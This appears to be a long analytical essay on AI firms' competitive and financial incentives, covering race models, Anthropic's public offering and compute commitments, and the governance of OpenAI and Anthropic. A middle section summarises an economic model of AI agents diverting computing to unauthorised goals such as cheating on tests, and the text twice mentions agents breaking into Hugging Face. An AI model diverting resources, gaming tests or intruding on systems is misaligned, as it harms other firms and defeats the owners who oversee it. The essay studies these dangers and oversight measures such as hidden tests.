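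The race models apply only if the prize goes mainly to the winner. So far the AI market hasn't worked that way, since OpenAI and Anthropic each earn billions of dollars a year and neither has driven the other out. But the race models describe a later stage, when AI speeds up AI research and a small lead might grow quickly. Even then, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI*, it isn't obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

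Companies' and governments' beliefs about the prize may matter more than the prize itself. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump said of the contest with China at the signing, "you're probably not going to have a second place". People who believe this will race even if they are wrong, so changing their minds could slow them down. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning lengthens the period from 18 months to 29 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

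For competition to reduce safety, precautions must also slow development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues without qualification that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, but it doesn't measure the difference. The claim is plausible for some precautions. A month of testing can delay a release by a month, and chips used for safety research can't also train a stronger model.

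Some safety work also makes a product easier to sell, for example by stopping a coding model from deleting its users' files. The trade-off between safety and speed is probably sharpest for rare dangers that customers would never notice. The size of that trade-off matters a lot, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take full precautions once the advantage from skipping them is small enough. Estimating how many weeks each precaution delays a release would do more to settle how large the trade-off is than building another race model.

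Finally, a race requires that rivals be unable to commit to slowing down. After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of several rival companies voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Such support is compatible with a race, because both firms in the two-firm example would sincerely welcome a rule that slowed them both but would speed up until they had one. In the UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita similarly said that companies may ask for regulation because it would relieve the pressure to keep up.

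A common rule would be hard to design and enforce. Each company would gain by breaking it secretly, so somebody would have to check how the companies use their computing power. An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese companies, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that international cooperation is a realistic alternative to racing. Agreements between competitors can also break competition law, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise that concern. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A limit on research would let those companies keep their customers and make it harder for newcomers to catch up, so their support for a limit is weak evidence that it would serve the public.

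## How raising and committing capital limits a company's choices

A frontier company that wanted to slow down would have to consider its own finances as well as its rivals. Such a company has usually sold shares at a price based on expected rapid growth, paid its staff partly in those shares and signed contracts for years of computing power. All of these make a delay more expensive, even if no rival is close behind.

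Purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy computing power or other inputs in future years, limit a company's choices most directly because they make delay more expensive. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a month and use $60 million of computing. If the company rents computing only when needed, each month of delay costs it $40 million in profit. If it has already committed to the computing, it pays the $60 million either way, so each month of delay costs it the full $100 million.

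The company can recover some of this by using the idle computers to serve more customers with its existing models, or to run safety tests that would otherwise have needed extra computing. So although spare capacity makes waiting more expensive, it also makes it cheaper to run tests during the wait.

### Anthropic's finances and share offering

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, as Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) compares its two latest quarters:

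| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (2026) lists a $2 billion charge for matching donations, which used no cash. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't mean the company was running out of money. Anthropic also bought $5 billion of computing at high short-term prices because customers wanted more than it had booked. It usually books 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess demand and can lose money by committing to too little as well as too much.

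In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and about $2 billion to its co-founders, who sold some of their own shares. SpaceX, which held the previous record, had raised $75 billion in June, or $85.7 billion after its banks used an option to buy extra shares. Anthropic's banks have a similar option, which Moran reports could bring its total to $93.5 billion. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and trading opened the next day at $111.50 a share.

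Anthropic's revenue is much less certain than its bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, though it has begun offering discounts to customers who commit to several years of minimum spending.

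Anthropic depends on a small number of customers, but less than it used to. Two customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest together supplied about 25%, and none supplied more than 10%.

### Which commitments Anthropic can cancel

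The reported total of Anthropic's commitments rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. In late September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported at least $518 billion, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. After Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reported up to $807 billion. The updated filing of 2 November gave $895.4 billion.

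The totals count different things, so Anthropic did not sign $377 billion of new contracts in those five weeks. Kahn, for example, arrived at $475 billion for cloud computing alone and as much as $750 billion after adding chip leases. But some of the growth during the year was real, since commitments to buy rather than lease rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion.

Anthropic's largest computing contracts differ in how firmly they bind it. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the computing. It can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaks them. But it can end its contract of up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI unit on 90 days' notice from March 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* lists the SpaceX contract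 as one that Anthropic cannot cancel, but Muppidi and Hirsch, as well as Infobae, describe the notice period.

Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, $213.8 billion either comes with a right to terminate or depends on conditions such as financing, finished buildings or regulators' approval, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic can't easily get out of the remaining $682 billion or so, roughly three-quarters of the total. The total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on more of Google's chips.

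Anthropic has until 2045 to pay the whole sum. About $70 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and the total due by the end of 2030 is $447.5 billion. Payments between those dates therefore average about $116 billion a year. At the pace of its latest quarter, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, which also has to cover staff and other costs. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

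Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash at the end of September and received about $105 billion more from its public offering and the accompanying private share sale. Even with no revenue, this money would cover the first year's commitments more than three times over, and about half of everything due by the end of 2030. Anthropic therefore has enough cash to delay a model by several months, but not enough to go several years without growth.

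When Anthropic's shares began to trade, Amodei said that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and that the offering had put it in a stronger financial position (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He is right about the finances, and the stronger position makes the promise easier to keep. But the money came from investors who expect the company to grow.

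OpenAI had promised to spend even more. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) put the company's commitments at $1.4 trillion in late 2025, when Altman expected annualised revenue of $20 billion by the end of the year. That is 70 times the expected revenue, compared with about 13 times revenue for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The comparison is rough because the dates differ by a year and headline totals can include deals that a company is free to drop.

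OpenAI's losses are a better reason to think it is under more pressure. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was more than twenty times Anthropic's, and in 2025 it forecast a loss of $74 billion for 2028.

### When shareholders prefer a bad gamble

In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described how debt can lead shareholders to prefer a risky project that is worth less overall. Economists call this risk-shifting. Suppose a firm owes 80 and must choose between a safe project that pays 100 and a gamble that pays either 180 or nothing, at even odds. The gamble pays only 90 on average, but after the debt is repaid it leaves shareholders an average of 50, compared with 20 from the safe project, because lenders bear the loss if it fails.

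| | Total | Lenders get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gamble succeeds | 180 | 80 | 100 |
| Gamble fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble on average | 90 | 40 | 50 |

The gamble is worth 10 less than the safe project in total but 30 more to the shareholders, because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. With no debt, shareholders would choose the safe project, worth 100, over the gamble, worth 90. In this example, they switch to the gamble once the firm owes more than 20.

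Lenders can anticipate this gamble. If they do, they will lend only 40 in return for a promise to repay 80, or insist on conditions that rule the gamble out. The firm may therefore be better off if it can convince them in advance that it will choose the safe project.

A cash reserve can change this result if lenders can claim it. If the firm also holds 60 in cash, shareholders get 80 from the safe project. They also average 80 from the gamble, getting 160 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, because the lenders then take all the cash. With more than 60 in cash, shareholders prefer the safe project because they would lose more of their own money if the gamble failed.

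AI companies have relied mostly on equity, so the example doesn't describe them well. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares will bear most of the loss if the company fails. Its purchase commitments resemble debt because Anthropic must pay its suppliers before its shareholders get anything. Unlike old debt, the commitments also provide computing, which is valuable as long as customers still want it.

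Risk-shifting could become a more serious problem if growth stopped. The shares might then lose most of their value, while Anthropic would spend its cash on computing that nobody needed and the payments would continue. Shareholders with little left to lose could reasonably prefer a desperate attempt to catch up. This would be a safety problem if the quickest way to recover were to release a model before finishing its tests, but not if the company gambled on an expensive new product that was safe.

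Some of Anthropic's funding would become more expensive if its revenue fell short. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic in place of cash for certain lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, which would add nearly $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so a $1,000 note would buy about $1,176 of shares. Terms like these give a company a reason to launch a product in time to meet a revenue target. Anthropic says money from the share offering could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and funding.

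### Growth, staff shares and the next funding round

A high valuation doesn't oblige a company to do anything, but it gives the company more to lose if it disappoints investors. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion. Starting from $68 billion a year, revenue would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year for four years. When trading began, investors valued the company at about twice that earlier valuation.

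Investors also expect Anthropic to keep more of each dollar it earns. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst estimated that the company kept 44% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, and said it would have to keep 70% to justify the expected share price. Monitoring a model while customers use it also takes computing power, so a company trying to raise its margin has a reason to spend less on monitoring, unless customers will pay for the protection.

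If Anthropic's share price fell by half tomorrow, the company would have as much cash as before, and its founders, who keep control of the vote, could ignore the fall for a while. But it would matter the next time the company needed money. Raising $50 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion means giving new investors about 2.4% of the company, compared with about 9% at a valuation of $500 billion. A company that expects to raise money again soon, as OpenAI does, has a stronger reason to protect its valuation than one with several years of cash.

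A fall in the share price would also affect staff. Anthropic's employees and other holders have options on 1.77 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company at the offering, and the company has set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new plan. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth more as the share price rises and nothing if the share price stays below the fixed price. Suppose an employee has options to buy 10,000 shares at $20 each. The options are worth $630,000 at the offer price of $83 and $915,000 at the opening price of $111.50, so a 34% rise in the share price increases their value by 45%.

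Stock options can also lead employees to prefer gambles, even in a company with no debt. Suppose the safe project would make a share worth 100, and the gamble would make it worth either 180 or nothing, with equal probability. An employee with the right to buy at 80 gets 20 from the safe project and an average of 50 from the gamble, just as the indebted firm's shareholders did. An early employee with the right to buy at 5 gets 95 from the safe project and an average of 87.5 from the gamble, and so prefers the safe project.

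The people most tempted to gamble should therefore be recent employees whose options have an exercise price close to the current share price. Even they may be cautious, because a typical employee has much more of their wealth in one company than an outside investor does. Staff can also become less dependent on the share price by selling shares once the company allows it.

### Market prices and misaligned AI agents

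The contracts for computing raise the wider question of whether companies together are installing too much AI. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies this with a mathematical model of an economy in which firms give computing power to AI agents that may misuse it. Pinter finds that market prices restrain the agents, but not always enough.

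Each firm in the model has a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. Its AI agent uses some of the capacity for productive work and diverts the rest, b, to a task that the owner didn't authorise, such as cheating on a test. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise

m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b ÷ b₀)

where m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep after any disaster, and ψ is the weight that the agent gives to its score on the unauthorised task. The constant b₀ sets how quickly extra diversion stops adding to the score. The agent cares about profit too, so it stops diverting when another unit would cost it more in profit than it would gain in score. If ψ is small enough, it may not divert anything, even though its objective is misaligned.

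Wages affect how much agents divert. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use and want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed in the model, so the wage falls until firms employ all of them again. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to productive work.

With the values in Pinter's main illustration, the paper's formulas imply that output falls by about 13% if agents go from diverting nothing to diverting half of all capacity. The profit from one more unit of useful AI would rise by 59% if wages stayed the same, because useful AI would be scarcer. Wages also fall, which brings the rise to 74%.

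Shared risk has the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that diversion anywhere makes a disaster more likely for everyone, and cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of an agent's unauthorised actions harming other firms. A disaster destroys profits but doesn't affect the agent's score, so as a disaster becomes more likely, the agent can expect less profit from useful work and diversion becomes more attractive. This feedback disappears if a disaster would reduce the score as much as it reduces profit.

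When the feedback is strong, the same economy can end up in very different states. In Pinter's illustration, a disaster would destroy 99% of output, and everyone's expectations turn out to be correct at three levels of diversion: about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. At the lowest level, the chance of disaster is about 14%, so useful work is still profitable. At the highest level, the chance is about 99%, and the agents have almost no profit to lose by diverting. The middle level is unstable because a small error in expectations leads to a larger one.

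#### When markets install too much or too little

Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. Each owner anticipates what its own agent will do but ignores three effects of its decision on everyone else:

- When all firms install more AI, wages rise, so useful work becomes less profitable and agents divert more of the new capacity.
- The extra diversion raises the risk of disaster, which makes useful work less attractive still.
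- People face a greater chance of losing their income in the disaster itself.

All three effects lead firms to install too much computing, as long as the feedback from shared risk is not too strong. In Pinter's numerical example, each firm installs 1 unit when about 0.86 would be best for people overall. The last two effects are externalities, and they would arise even if every firm bought its computing with its own money.

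The result can reverse in an economy with two industries. In one example, one industry makes software and the other makes devices that run it. The software industry's agents divert 61% of their capacity, and the device industry's agents divert 0.25%. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, so the software agents have more to gain from useful work and divert less. Adding a little capacity to the device industry reduces total diversion and leaves people better off, but the market installs too little capacity there.

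Pinter repeated the calculation with 27 combinations of the weights that agents give to their scores. Adding capacity to the second industry left people better off in 25 of them, but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 of those 25, the benefit from higher prices outweighed the extra risk. The exception disappears if customers can easily replace one industry's product with the other's, because software then doesn't become valuable enough to draw its agents back to work.

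A tax on AI capacity could therefore help or harm, depending on which industry is taxed. In the same example, a small tax on the software industry's capacity helps, a tax on the device industry's capacity does harm, and an equal tax on both helps overall. Setting a different tax for each industry would require measurements that nobody has yet.

Pinter finds it more promising to spend money on checking agents' work, for example with hidden tests. More checking doesn't always help if capacity stays the same, because it raises wages and so weakens the discipline from prices. But if firms move a small part of their spending from computing to checking, people end up better off. A long contract for computing makes that shift harder, because a firm that discovers its agents are misbehaving can't take back money it has already promised to the supplier.

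#### A mild estimate supplied by AI models

To gauge the likely size of these effects, Pinter asked versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to supply values for the model of one industry. Each gave three assessments of 10,000 imaginary software firms over a year. Their central answers imply that agents would divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a disaster that destroys at least 5% of output. Shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, and none of the central answers made a second, worse outcome possible.

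These results are reassuring only if the AI models' guesses were accurate. Pinter acknowledges that the low level of diversion comes mostly from those guesses, so the calculation can't confirm it. The calculation mainly shows that shared risk would add little if diversion and the danger from it were as low as guessed. In two of the 36 alternative scenarios that the AI models proposed, the chance of disaster was about 68% and 83%. Pinter suggests replacing the guesses with data on how much capacity real agents divert and how they respond to firms' rewards and to market prices.

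## Legal structures meant to limit investors' control

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Votes bring control rights, the legal power to appoint directors and decide what a company does. An investor who buys 60% of an ordinary company's shares can choose its directors, who can then replace the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both needed investors' money but tried to avoid giving investors this power.

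### Five ways to take money without giving up control

A company can limit investors' control by putting a nonprofit in charge. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can buy votes in it. If it appoints the company's directors, investors can buy any number of the company's shares and still not choose the board. The nonprofit's own directors owe their legal duties to its charitable purpose. Typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue them for neglecting that purpose, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter.

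A cap on returns can change which plans investors prefer. Suppose a safe plan would return 12 times an investor's money, and a gamble has a 10% chance of returning 150 times and otherwise returns nothing. The gamble averages 15 times, so the investor prefers it. With a cap of 100 times, the gamble averages 10 times, and the investor prefers the safe plan. But the cap makes no difference if investors don't think any plan could return more than 100 times their money.

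In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it materially affects, as well as shareholders' interests. Suppose the directors could prevent some harm to outsiders by delaying a model, at a cost to shareholders of $1 billion. If they took care and had no conflict of interest, a court won't second-guess them whether they delay the model or release it. Benefit status also doesn't change shareholders' voting rights, so investors with a majority of the votes can still elect directors who favour profit.

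A trust can take some votes away from investors. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees manage it badly. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead. If a purpose trust owns a special share that carries the right to elect a company's directors, trustees with no financial interest in the company can choose its board.

Founders can also keep shares that carry far more votes than their economic value would justify. These shares protect whatever goals the founders have, including profit. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

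### OpenAI's board and the return of Sam Altman

OpenAI combined nonprofit control with capped returns when it added its for-profit arm in 2019. The nonprofit's board oversaw the whole organisation, while new companies beneath it sold stakes to investors and gave stakes to staff. Investors agreed to limit their profits to at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them on its website to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". They would have no claim on licences for AGI, the technology OpenAI had set out to build.

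The cap was so high that, at the maximum rate, the $10 billion Microsoft invested in early 2023 could have returned $1 trillion, more than OpenAI was worth in the spring of 2026.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board's legal position was strong because investors couldn't outvote it and it had no duty to maximise profit. Altman had helped design this legal structure, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Within five days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

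The board could choose who ran OpenAI, but it couldn't make anyone work for that person. Large numbers of employees threatened to resign, and they risked little because Microsoft assured all of them jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the firing, some outside investors began to withdraw from the purchase and considered marking their own stakes down to zero.

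That doesn't prove staff acted for money. Even on fixed salaries, they might have rebelled out of loyalty to Altman or because they thought the board had behaved badly. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The crisis is therefore good evidence that a board's legal power can fail when staff and suppliers oppose it, but weaker evidence that the profit motive overrode safety concerns.

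### The 2025 recapitalisation and Musk's lawsuit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the business, so it has far more control than a 26% shareholder normally would.

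The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and OpenAI accepted conditions so that they would not oppose it. Its memorandum with California confirms the Foundation's power over directors. It also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that this arrangement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

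Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether to approve a release, after an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The committee has to step in to stop a release. It could also have demanded safer test environments before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in doesn't show whether the committee had tried, but its authority over procedures was not enough to prevent the attack.

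Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Aprill commented that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, adds that many of these directors joined after Altman's return. Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the commercial board without a vote.

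Even with separate directors, the Foundation would still have a financial interest in OpenAI. When its stake was worth $130 billion, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would have cost it $13 billion it could have spent on charity. Directors who care only about the Foundation's charitable work would therefore still have a reason to dislike the delay.

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI who now runs a rival, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable mission to enrich themselves. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. If he had won, the court could have forced OpenAI to restore its nonprofit structure.

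On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued after the time limits of three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach its mission failed for the same reason, while a separate competition claim remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

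The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. It also produced evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that the organization probably needed a for-profit arm.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic uses the other three devices. It is a public benefit corporation, a purpose trust chooses most of its directors, and its seven co-founders control the ordinary shareholder vote. Anthropic calls this a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" in its prospectus.

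| Decision | Who has the deciding say |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing four of the seven directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Electing the other three | The co-founders, through the shareholder vote |
| Other matters put to shareholders | Usually the co-founders |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Overruling the Trust | The co-founders and employees together |

The co-founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which they hold through a company they own together. The share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic sells, but gives no right to profits. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of the seven can normally decide, but Amodei can't decide alone.

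If the co-founders can't reach a majority, for example because one is absent and the rest split evenly, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportion as the votes of the Class A shares, the kind that Anthropic sold to the public. If 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, so do 60% of Class F votes, and it passes. When the co-founders do reach a majority, ordinary shareholders lose any vote in which that majority opposes them. Anthropic warns that ordinary shareholders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome". They can sell their shares or sue, but they can't replace the management.

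Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the first draft of Anthropic's prospectus contained no founder share, which would give the co-founders voting control. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reports that the company was asking existing shareholders to approve one in September 2026. Investors wanted the shares enough to buy them on these terms.

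The Class F share has no fixed expiry date, but it starts to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible co-founders for 90 days in a row. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic takes the share back without payment after another 450 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. But The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the whole board would move to staggered three-year terms, so even a majority would need several years to replace all of those directors.

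Anthropic's founders still have financial incentives. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $2 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $400 million.

#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

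Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 for decisions whose consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic" (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The Trust's single Class T share has no economic value and no votes on general matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees could not dismiss Amodei directly, but they could replace the four directors they elect, and the new majority could dismiss him.

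Trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another. Anthropic chose the first five, and its founders took part in the selection. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

In October 2026 the Trust had one empty seat and four members: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. thezvi concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Even expert trustees would have limited influence, because they choose directors but don't run the company. Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

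Critics doubted the Trust's power even before the founders had their special share. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's legal advisers had described this as a failsafe to protect shareholders from the trustees' actions.

According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the new structure lets the co-founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees vote through special Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they pledge to charity. Employees who have pledged most of their shares have less to gain personally from a higher share price, although their charities would benefit.

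Time reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried clients in 2023 that OpenAI's crisis, in which staff threatened to leave unless their chief executive returned, couldn't happen at Anthropic. He may be right that the company would avoid such chaos, but its founders and staff could still prevail over its overseers by voting instead of threatening to leave.

### The amoral drift argument

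Amoral drift is a company's gradual loss of its social commitments under market pressure. The economists Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart, who coined the term, argue that it can happen even if most shareholders care about the public.

Suppose a bidder wants to buy a company and run it in a way that does $3 million of damage to outsiders. A small shareholder would gain $100 by accepting the offer, and cares as much about a dollar of damage to outsiders as about losing 20 cents. If the decision were theirs alone, they would refuse, because the damage would matter to them as much as losing $600,000. But if they have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the expected damage is $300, which matters to them as much as losing $60. That is less than the $100 they would gain, so they accept, as do thousands of other shareholders like them.

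Directors who fear such a bid have a reason to adopt the harmful strategy first. Hart and Zingales add that even without a bidder, directors may adopt it because they believe the law requires them to maximise share value.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the argument to AI companies, where staff and suppliers may be a greater threat to the mission than shareholders. The adapted version has five premises:

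1. An AI company depends on skilled people and computing power, both of which are scarce.
2. A young company lacks the cash to pay for them and can't easily borrow, so it pays partly in shares.
3. Staff and suppliers with shares gain from risky but profitable choices that they might oppose if they had only a salary or a supply contract.
4. They can cripple the company by leaving, whereas an ordinary shareholder can only sell.
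5. Trusts, nonprofit boards and benefit status limit shareholders' votes and lawsuits, but don't stop staff or suppliers from leaving.

A company can therefore drift towards profit even if its investors have no votes. OpenAI's crisis fits premises 1, 4 and 5 well, though the chapter describes its account of people's motives there as speculation.

Premise 2 described Anthropic better before 2026. With more than $200 billion available after its share offering, Anthropic could pay staff and suppliers entirely in cash for some time. It still gives employees shares, perhaps because rivals do. It also buys computing from several companies, so no single supplier has as much power over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI. Amazon and Google own Class N shares, which normally have no vote, but they could still pressure Anthropic as its suppliers and resellers.

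Premise 3 is the least certain. Early employees whose options are already valuable can prefer a low-risk project, and some staff care more about the mission than about their shares. Staff can also use their power in favour of safety, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety. But such departures leave the company with fewer people to object to later decisions.

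### Legal room to give up profit

Hart and Zingales proposed founder control as one remedy, along with charter provisions that forbid harmful conduct and boards like those of charitable foundations. Anthropic's structure addresses their original argument well, because a bidder could buy every Class A share and still lose a shareholder vote by 50.1% to 49.9%. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that the structure could obstruct an unwanted takeover.

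Benefit status addresses the belief that directors must maximise profit. Anthropic told investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* in The Straits Times. It also warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities, according to *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* in NDTV Profit. Shareholders who bought after reading these warnings would find it hard to claim that they had not expected a costly delay.

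Legal permission to delay a release is a good reply to the claim that the law forces a company to put profit first. It is a weaker reply to the claim that staff and suppliers force it to, because permission doesn't help if the people who build the models then leave. Cash might help more, since the company could use it to pay replacements and buy computing elsewhere.

The Harvard chapter proposes giving staff extra shares if their company meets safety goals over three years, and fewer shares if it has accidents. This would bring back the multitask problem, because safety is hard to measure and somebody would have to judge it. The chapter suggests using an outside body, such as Anthropic's Trust. Three years is also too short for dangers that emerge later, and few recruits would accept a much longer wait for their pay.

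A company could instead borrow from lenders who share its aims and use the money to pay staff in cash. Under one design, it wouldn't have to repay the debt if it met its social goals, so abandoning them after borrowing $1 billion would cost it $1 billion. Under another, cheap loans would turn into shares if the founders dropped the mission, reducing existing shareholders' stake in the company. Few lenders would accept such terms, and an AI company needs tens of billions of dollars.

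There is little evidence on whether benefit corporations behave differently from ordinary companies. The chapter reports mixed opinions among legal scholars and very few public lawsuits against directors over a company's purpose. The small number of lawsuits could mean that directors honour their commitments, or that nobody can enforce them. Some scholars think the status adds almost nothing, because courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide discretion to consider people other than shareholders.

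Research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, is a little more informative. These companies have been fairly profitable and seem to keep to their missions better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. OpenAI, whose boards overlap, does not fit this condition well. Other studies suggest that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, which may be hard for Anthropic's trustees because they serve one-year terms.

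Investors needn't expect founder control to lower their returns. In Ritter's data since 1980, technology companies that went public with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because the most promising companies find it easiest to impose such terms. The figures measure only returns, so they don't show whether founders used their control to protect anyone other than investors.

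### Who can hold the company to account

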